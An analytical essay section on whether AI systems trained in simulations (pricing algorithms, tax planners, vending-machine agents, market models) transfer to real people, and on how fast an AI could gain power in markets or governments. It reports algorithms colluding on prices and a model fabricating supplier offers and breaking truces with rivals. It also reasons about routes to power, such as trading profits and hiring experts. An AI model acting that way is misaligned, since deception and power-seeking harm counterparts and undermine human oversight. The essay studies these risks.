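Learned behaviour can also depend on the particular opponents or colleagues in training. The clearest evidence comes from pricing algorithms. In earlier simulations, pairs of algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) tested whether such algorithms would still collude with rivals they had not trained with.

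The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table estimating how good each action is in each situation. Each of two firms could choose among 20 prices and remembered both firms' last prices, so each table covered 400 situations and had 8,000 entries. The share of prices chosen at random fell to about half after 173,000 periods and to less than 2 per cent after a million. Training normally ended when neither firm's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

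When Eschenbaum and colleagues matched algorithms from separate training runs, collusion consistently broke down and the firms competed instead. Each algorithm had learned to respond to the behavior of one partner, much as an overfitted trading rule responds to chance patterns in one stretch of data. Algorithms that kept learning could restore the collusion, but the researchers thought this would take too long in a real market.

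They then let each algorithm see only its own last price, which reduced the number of situations from 400 to 20. With less chance to learn a partner's quirks, the algorithms learned simpler patterns, and in some settings they also colluded with unfamiliar rivals. The researchers therefore advise regulators to watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms.

The AI Economist's workers also train with one fixed group of other workers. A worker may learn when one builder runs short of wood and then trade badly with another. The random taxes early in training prepare workers for many tax schedules but not for unfamiliar trading partners. Nobody has shown that this distorts the recommended taxes, but mixing workers from separate training runs could test whether it does.

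Later research on pricing suggests that the breakdown is common but not inevitable. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) concludes that trained pricing algorithms are easy to fool and would be risky to use without close supervision. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which collusion faded when algorithms were paired with new partners, then returned after about 40,000 rounds. That is about 110 years if firms change prices daily, but less than five if they change them hourly.

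Luo and colleagues then asked whether firms would choose collusive algorithms if each could pick its own strategy and way of adapting. When firms had equal costs, collusion was an equilibrium for all three kinds of algorithm they tested, including language models, but it was much weaker when costs differed. However, *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion.

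*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, also describes some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose by 28 per cent when both adopted pricing software, while prices did not change where a station had no local competitor. The competing stations' algorithms may have had years to adjust to each other, or may have been similar in design. So although the laboratory result shows that collusion learned with one partner may not carry over to another, it does not show that algorithms in use will always compete.

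### Rules tested on new people

In the AI Economist's online experiment, the learned tax performed reasonably well with human players, which is limited evidence that a policy learned in simulation can transfer to people. Two other studies instead trained the simulated players to imitate people.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used an online investment game for groups of four. Players began with unequal sums and decided how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a redistribution rule divided it among them. The researchers trained neural networks to copy how people had played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these artificial players.

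New participants tried the learned rule and a conventional one, then voted between them. A majority chose the learned rule over equal shares, over shares based on the amount each player contributed, and over shares based on the fraction of their own money each player contributed. The learned rule rewarded players who contributed a large fraction of their money and gave little to those who kept most of it.

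Koster and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. Players received money from a common pool and chose how much to return, and the pool could run out if they returned too little. The learned rule gave more when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to players who had returned little. With human players, it produced a larger and more equal surplus than the rules it was compared with. The researchers also wrote a simpler rule based on the learned one, and players preferred the simpler rule.

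These artificial players were more like people than the AI Economist's workers were, but they had learned from behaviour under earlier rules, so Lucas's objection applied to them directly. The researchers answered it by testing the new rules on new people. The new rules' success shows that the artificial players were accurate enough for these games. But the games were short, the stakes were small, and players could not hide money, move elsewhere or spend years looking for loopholes.

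### Possible remedies and their costs

One remedy is to train a policy on many different simulated populations. In the tax example, a planner could train on both versions of the workers equally often. The single rate with the highest average revenue is about 65 per cent. It raises 55 coins out of a possible 58 if the elasticity is 0.25, and 32 out of a possible 36 if it is 1. A planner trained only on the workers with an elasticity of 0.25 would set an 80 per cent tax, which raises only 23 coins if the elasticity is 1.

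This protects the planner only if the true elasticity is within or near the range used in training. If the true elasticity is 3, the 65 per cent tax raises 8 coins, while the existing 30 per cent tax raises 30. A wider range would reduce that risk but make the policy more cautious where caution is unnecessary. Eschenbaum and colleagues also note, from research on other learning programs, that random variation doesn't always prevent overfitting.

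Empirical game-theoretic analysis addresses the dependence of learned strategies on their training partners. It builds a table of how strategies perform against one another and can then search for strategies that are not yet in the table.

1. Choose a few strategies and simulate every combination of them.
2. Record the average payoff to each player.
3. Find an equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching to another strategy on the list.
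4. Train a new strategy to do as well as possible against that equilibrium.
5. Add it to the list and repeat until new strategies bring little gain.

Luo and colleagues used the first three steps in their pricing study. They grouped trained strategies by how well each one cooperated with its partners and withstood an opponent designed to exploit it, then compared samples from each group.

The number of strategy combinations to evaluate rises quickly with the number of players. With ten strategies available, two identical firms have 55 combinations, while ten interchangeable workers have 92,378. A planner would also need a new table for every tax it considered. *The AI Economist* says such methods are hard to apply to its economy, partly because the workers have an unlimited range of possible strategies. Even a complete analysis would cover only the goals and actions in the simulator, so it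 would not reveal that people might hide income.

Designers can use evidence from real policy changes to correct the simulated people's goals. If a government once raised its flat tax from 30 to 35 per cent, incomes should have fallen by about 1.8 per cent with an elasticity of 0.25 and by 7.1 per cent with an elasticity of 1. A designer could choose the elasticity that fits the actual change in incomes, then test it by forecasting the effect of a different reform.

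But governments run few clean experiments of this kind. If average income also varies by 3 per cent for unrelated reasons, the two predictions are less than two standard deviations apart, so one reform would be weak evidence. Using real data also doesn't make a simulator ready for use. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to the AI Economist, describes its work as a proof of concept and does not endorse its learned policies for actual policymaking.

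Past reforms also cannot reveal a response that begins only at tax rates above those they covered. If workers start to hide income when the tax passes 40 per cent, a simulator fitted to a rise from 30 to 35 per cent would still not predict this.

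## What can an AI system learn about markets and institutions from simulation?

An AI system that trains on a simulated population can learn only the responses that the designers made possible, so it might not encounter tax evasion until it deals with real taxpayers. This bears on the AI safety question of how quickly an AI system could become good enough at dealing with people to gain power in markets or governments. A sceptic could argue that it would take a long time.

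1. To gain power in markets and institutions, an AI system must be good at handling other people's reactions.
2. Past records and simulators do not contain people's reactions to a new actor.
3. The system can therefore learn those reactions only by acting in the real world, where feedback is slow and costly, and where others can see what it is doing.
4. So it cannot gain this skill quickly.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, and the people closest to it have defended only parts of it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that AI now has to improve through use, as self-driving cars did over decades. This supports the claim that live feedback is slow. But slow adoption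 by thousands of organisations is different from slow learning by one system, and a fund can give a trading program real money without waiting for anyone else to do so.

According to the magazine Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions. This is a related limit, though shopkeepers and traders mostly need to predict more common events, such as a rival cutting its prices. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), advises policymakers to prepare for unforeseeable effects of AI instead of relying on predictions.

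*ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes their general view. It accepts that adoption is slow and that benchmarks can misrepresent how useful AI is, but argues that AI may still change human life more than any earlier technology. That could be true even if AI systems learned slowly about how people react.

A more direct objection is that past records do contain reactions to earlier newcomers. A language model's training data includes accounts of established shops undercutting new ones and of taxpayers avoiding new taxes. People who enter a market for the first time also have no record of how others will react to them, and some succeed. The sceptic can therefore claim only that reactions to an AI system may differ from those in the records by enough to matter. The argument also does not cover other ways of gaining power, such as breaking into computers.

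### A simulation that forecast a new market rule

In the late 1990s, a company called BiosGroup built an agent-based model of the Nasdaq stock market to forecast the effects of reducing the tick size, the smallest step between two prices. Nasdaq was planning to reduce it from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent, and began to do so in March 2001. *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes the model and compares its forecasts with what followed.

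The model simulated trading in one stock, whose underlying value moved at random. Investors received a noisy estimate of that value and traded with market makers. The market makers followed strategies based on Nasdaq records that identified the firm behind each trade. Some also used reinforcement learning, and new strategies replaced those of traders who went bankrupt.

Some simulated traders outbid other orders by a single tick, as in the quote matching described earlier. The researchers called these strategies parasitic. If the highest bid for 1,000 shares was $20 a share, outbidding it cost an extra $62.50 with the old tick size and $10 with the new one. In the simulation, smaller ticks made this tactic more effective, and when many traders used it, prices followed the share's underlying value less closely.

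| Forecast made before the change | Outcome that Outkin reported in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Prices will reflect a share's value less accurately | Strong but indirect evidence for this |
| Trading volume will rise, perhaps by 15 to 600 per cent | None given |
| The effect on investors' wealth is unclear | Some types of investor did not benefit |
| Market makers will change strategy abruptly | Unambiguous support |
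| The gap between bid and offer may cluster more often at certain sizes | Significant clustering of quotes |
| Outbidding by one tick may become more effective | More traders stepping ahead of customers' orders |

In his slides *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (2019), Outkin claims that five of the six forecasts came true but doesn't say which one failed. It was probably the forecast about volume, which is missing from his earlier list of successes. That was also the only forecast with numbers, and its range was wide. If 100 million shares traded on a normal day, any volume from 115 million to 700 million would have fitted the forecast.

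Several of the other forecasts were hard to get wrong. Almost any result would fit a forecast that the effect on wealth would be unclear, and finding clusters of quotes after the change does not show that clusters had become more common. The researchers had already seen market makers change strategy abruptly in data from 1997, when Nasdaq cut the tick size from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth. They also judged their own forecasts, relying largely on a study that Nasdaq published in 2001, during a long fall in technology shares.

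The forecast about outbidding is more impressive, because it concerned a reaction to a rule that Nasdaq had not yet introduced. Later research supports the mechanism but not the claim that smaller ticks are simply harmful. *Tick Sizes and Market Quality* (Barardehi, Dixon and colleagues, 2022) studied a US trial that raised the tick size for some shares and later lowered it again. It describes a trade-off in which small ticks let prices settle more accurately but worsen undercutting and complexity. *Sub Penny and Queue Jumping* finds that getting ahead of an order by less than a cent is associated with a better order book, especially for large companies, although traders also do this more in shares that were already easy to trade.

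The Nasdaq simulation is therefore a counterexample to the strong claim that simulated traders never react to anything new. Its designers could work out who would gain from a smaller tick, and the simulated traders pursued that gain. But the designers needed records that most outsiders cannot get. Even with these records, the simpler simulated strategies reproduced the real ones with a precision of only 60 to 70 per cent.

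Outkin's slides also list ways real traders can make such a forecast fail. They can stop trading, move to another market, lobby the regulator or open a competing exchange. A simulated market maker can do none of these unless someone has programmed the option.

### A simulated shop and three real ones

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a language model can run a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the site. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Its score is the money in its account at the end, averaged over five runs.

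In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so the best model earned roughly a quarter of that.

Simulated customers buy more or less depending on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week, but they do not discuss the shopkeeper with one another or look for ways to trick it. Real customers did both in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's offices. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

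The second phase used newer models and better tools, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the model check costs and delivery times before answering a request. A second AI agent, meant to act as a strict manager, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it was added, but refunds tripled, and the manager agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

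The customers adapted too. Employees grew tired of asking for discounts, and this helped the shop's profits, but they moved on to other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the model was ready to sign until another employee pointed out that US law forbids it. Another persuaded the model, without evidence, that his colleagues had all voted for his choice of name for the manager. When Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try the system, they ruined the business. Futurism reports that the system spent its money on a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, among other things.

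The comparison between simulation and reality is imperfect because the second phase of Project Vend used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, which are older than the models that now lead Vending-Bench 2, and because many of the customers were trying to make the AI fail. Andon Labs has since had newer models run a shop and a café open to the public, and both businesses have also done badly.

The shop opened in San Francisco in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 was left after five months. Revenue was about $20,000, and the AI model cost about the same. The agent charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. However, News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over the five months. A human manager would also have struggled to make a profit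 at that rent, and Andon Labs has no shop with a human manager for comparison.

The Stockholm café shows how misleading early feedback can be. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the café as a success two weeks after it opened. By November, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026), it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in. Some of the first customers may have come out of curiosity.

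One of the agent's mistakes at the café resembles the error Lucas described. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that the agent noticed unsold pastries going to waste over the summer and stopped ordering any fresh food. People who came in for lunch then walked out. The records of unsold pastries came from when the café still had food, so the agent could not tell from them how many customers the café would lose without it.

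Other mistakes had nothing to do with people's reactions. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The agent in San Francisco lost track of its own attendance policy, and an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before the agent recommended dismissal. Success in the simulation does not guarantee a profitable shop, but poor memory and poor practical knowledge may explain as much of the gap between simulated and real results as customers' reactions do.

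Andon Labs also used its experience with real vending machines to improve the simulator, adding late deliveries, suppliers who try to cheat and customers who demand refunds. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several AI agents run competing machines at the same site, so each faces rivals that respond to its actions.

Those rivals are other language models, and a year of competing with them may teach habits that work badly with people. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 made up competing offers when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals. Such tactics may be profitable in a game that has no courts, no reputation to lose, and ends after a year. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found that an earlier Claude model deceived others less and earned less, although results from one model are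 not enough to establish that its honesty caused the lower earnings.

### An auction that economists tested on people

Laboratory experiments fall between simulators and live trials, because real people react in them. In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission held its first auctions of radio licences. Several economists had proposed that bidding stay open on all the licences at once, since a licence for one area is often worth more to a company that also wins the neighbouring areas.

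Charles Plott and other researchers at the California Institute of Technology tested this format with paid participants. They set the amount of money each participant would receive for winning each licence, and told them in advance, so they could check whether the licences went to the people who valued them most. The format also worked well in the real auctions, and other countries copied it.

But professional bidders later found a tactic that the rules did not prohibit. In an auction that ran from 1996 to 1997, the telephone company US West was competing with a smaller firm for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that the smaller firm had been winning, using the last three digits to signal which licence its rival should give up. The smaller firm stopped bidding for Rochester. The Commission later restricted bidders to a short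 list of amounts.

Laboratory experiments showed that ordinary people could use the auction rules and reach a good result, but could not show how companies with millions of dollars at stake, expert advisers and experience of earlier auctions would bid under the same rules. An AI system that learned to bid against laboratory participants, or against simulated ones, would also lack experience of bidding against such companies.

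### Small footprints and cautious strategies

An AI system could avoid many market reactions by staying small. In the earlier example of market makers who charge for the price rise they expect, a fund that made 1 per cent of all purchases lost only 0.2 of its 20 basis points of profit. A system that small could rely on past data almost as if the market did not react.

The sceptic can reply that small trades bring little power. In the example of a share with $1 billion of trading a day, the news rule earned at most $26,700 per order. A fund that found 400 such opportunities a year would make about $10.7 million, and it would need over 90 equally profitable, unrelated strategies to make $1 billion. An AI system might find them, but current trading agents have not yet shown a reliable edge with even one. Copies of the same model may also trade together, like the accounts that rushed into one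 memecoin, and the market would react to their combined orders.

A strategy can also do well without an accurate forecast of the reaction. The earlier trader had an edge of 12 before its orders affected the market, and its cost of risk was twice the square of the trade size. Suppose the trader knows only that the edge falls by between 0 and 4 for each unit traded.

| Fall in the edge per unit | Profit at size 1 | Profit at size 3 | Best possible profit |
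|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | −18 | 6 |

A trade of size 1 makes money in every row, and would do so for any fall of less than 10, so a trader who chooses it does not need to learn the exact reaction. In a market that did not react, this cautious trader would earn 10, while a bolder one would earn 18. Caution may be a greater handicap in a contest for power, where a bolder rival may take the position first. Opponents can also study a fixed strategy and find its weak point, even if it did well against the reactions its designers had imagined.

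### How quickly live trials can correct a simulator

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful if the system can easily correct its errors afterwards. Suppose a simulator exaggerates market impact fourfold, as much as or less than some of the neural networks tested earlier did. For the news rule, which has an edge of 20 basis points, the best order would appear to be 0.25 per cent of daily volume instead of 4 per cent. The simulator would predict a peak impact of 20 basis points for that smaller order, when the true impact would be 5.

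About 70 of the short, randomly timed orders described earlier would be enough to detect the difference. A fund that traded many shares could place those within days, at little cost, and then increase its orders step by step. Live feedback on this kind of skill is therefore quick and inexpensive.

However, traders need to know some things that take much longer to learn than the cost of an order. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of returns before its average profit is twice the standard error. A fund may also have to wait months to learn how rivals will respond to a strategy, because trading more often does not make them notice it sooner. A strategy's success can prompt that response, as when returns on strategies fell after academics published findings about them.

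Governments have far fewer chances to correct a bad start, especially when they change political institutions rather than adjust a tax each year. If political parties need three elections to adjust to a new voting system, and elections come every four years, one trial takes 12 years. Records from other countries help, but their parties and voters differ. Rules that AI systems learned from artificial players have worked with new human players, but those were short games that researchers could repeat with as many groups as they could pay.

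The table ranks kinds of action from easiest to hardest to learn. The order is a judgement based on the cases above, and no study has measured it.

| Action | Time until useful feedback | Size of footprint | Others' incentive to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders in a heavily traded share | Minutes to days | Very small | Weak |
| Running a shop | Days to months | Its customers, staff and suppliers | Moderate, because a lenient manager is worth exploiting |
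| A large trading strategy | Days for costs, years for profits | A noticeable part of the trading in each share | Strong among competing funds |
| A new rule for a market or auction | Months to years | Everyone who trades or bids there | Strong, with expert help |
| A national tax | Years | Every taxpayer | Strong for those who owe the most |
| A change to a constitution | Decades | Everyone, including those who write later laws | Strong, and opponents may try to reverse it |

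The sceptical argument is weak for the actions at the top of the table and much stronger for those at the bottom. Practising the actions at the top would not obviously prepare a system for those at the bottom, since measuring the cost of an order teaches it little about how a parliament will treat a new tax.

The system could, however, use money from the easier actions to hire people who already understand the harder ones, or advise a government that already has the power to act. It would then need much less skill at handling reactions itself, which weakens the first step of the sceptic's argument. It would still have to judge whether the advice it bought was good, and its employees and opponents could also react to the system. An official who followed its advice on a new tax would wait just as long to find out how taxpayers responded.
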